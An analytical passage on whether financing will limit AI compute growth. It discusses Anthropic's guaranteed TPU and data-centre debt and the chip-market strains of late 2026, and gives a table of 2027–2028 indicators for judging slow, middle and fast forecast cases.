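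Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) argued that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its evidence was nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google TPUs, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with Google supporting the rent.

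The deals show that lenders were willing to take the risk in early 2026, but much of their confidence rested on guarantees from Broadcom and Google. Lenders would need those guarantees most if AI demand fell, but that would hurt Broadcom and Google as well as Anthropic and so leave the guarantees at their weakest.

Conditions have worsened since August. The PHLX index of chip shares lost about a quarter of its value in October and November, and Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending. Cloud companies can't rely on their own cash alone. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June finding that capital spending at the five largest was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Bank of America figures in IEEE ComSoc (2026) show that they had raised more than $300 billion of debt in 2026, compared with $136 billion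 in all of 2025. AI companies also earn a growing part of their revenue from one another, so a spending cut by one would reduce the income of several others, according to the same article.

Falling share prices haven't yet led to lower orders, and TSMC and Nvidia still report more demand than they can meet. If spending stopped growing in 2027, better chips would still raise additions by perhaps 1.4×, to about 46 million, and the total stock of compute would grow 1.9× that year. Spending would have to fall by half to slow that growth to about 1.4×.

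### Figures that would show the forecast failing

Several published numbers will show during 2027 and 2028 which case is closest. The thresholds for these numbers follow from the assumptions above, except the EUV tool thresholds, which are rough guesses.

| Figure | Middle case | Points to the slow case | Points to the fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents sold, second quarter of 2027 | about 17 million | under 14 million | over 21 million |
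| Capital spending of the four largest cloud companies, 2027 | about $1.2 trillion | under $1 trillion | over $1.5 trillion |
| Growth in TSMC's AI accelerator revenue at constant prices, 2027 | about 56% | under 40% | over 80% |
| New AI data-centre power worldwide, 2027 | about 49 GW | under 38 GW | over 67 GW |
| EUV tools shipped, 2028 | about 110 | 85 or fewer | 125 or more |

One quarter below the threshold is weak evidence, because it may reflect a lull between chip generations. Two or three such quarters after Rubin reaches high volume would be much stronger evidence.

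Rental prices and installation delays help identify what is limiting compute growth. If chip sales slow while the hourly price of a GPU rises, supply is the problem, and compute additions should recover when new memory plants and 3 nm lines open in 2028. If sales slow while rental prices fall, buyers have lost interest or run out of money, and new factories will make the surplus worse. If sales hold up but chips wait longer for installation, the shortage is in buildings or power.
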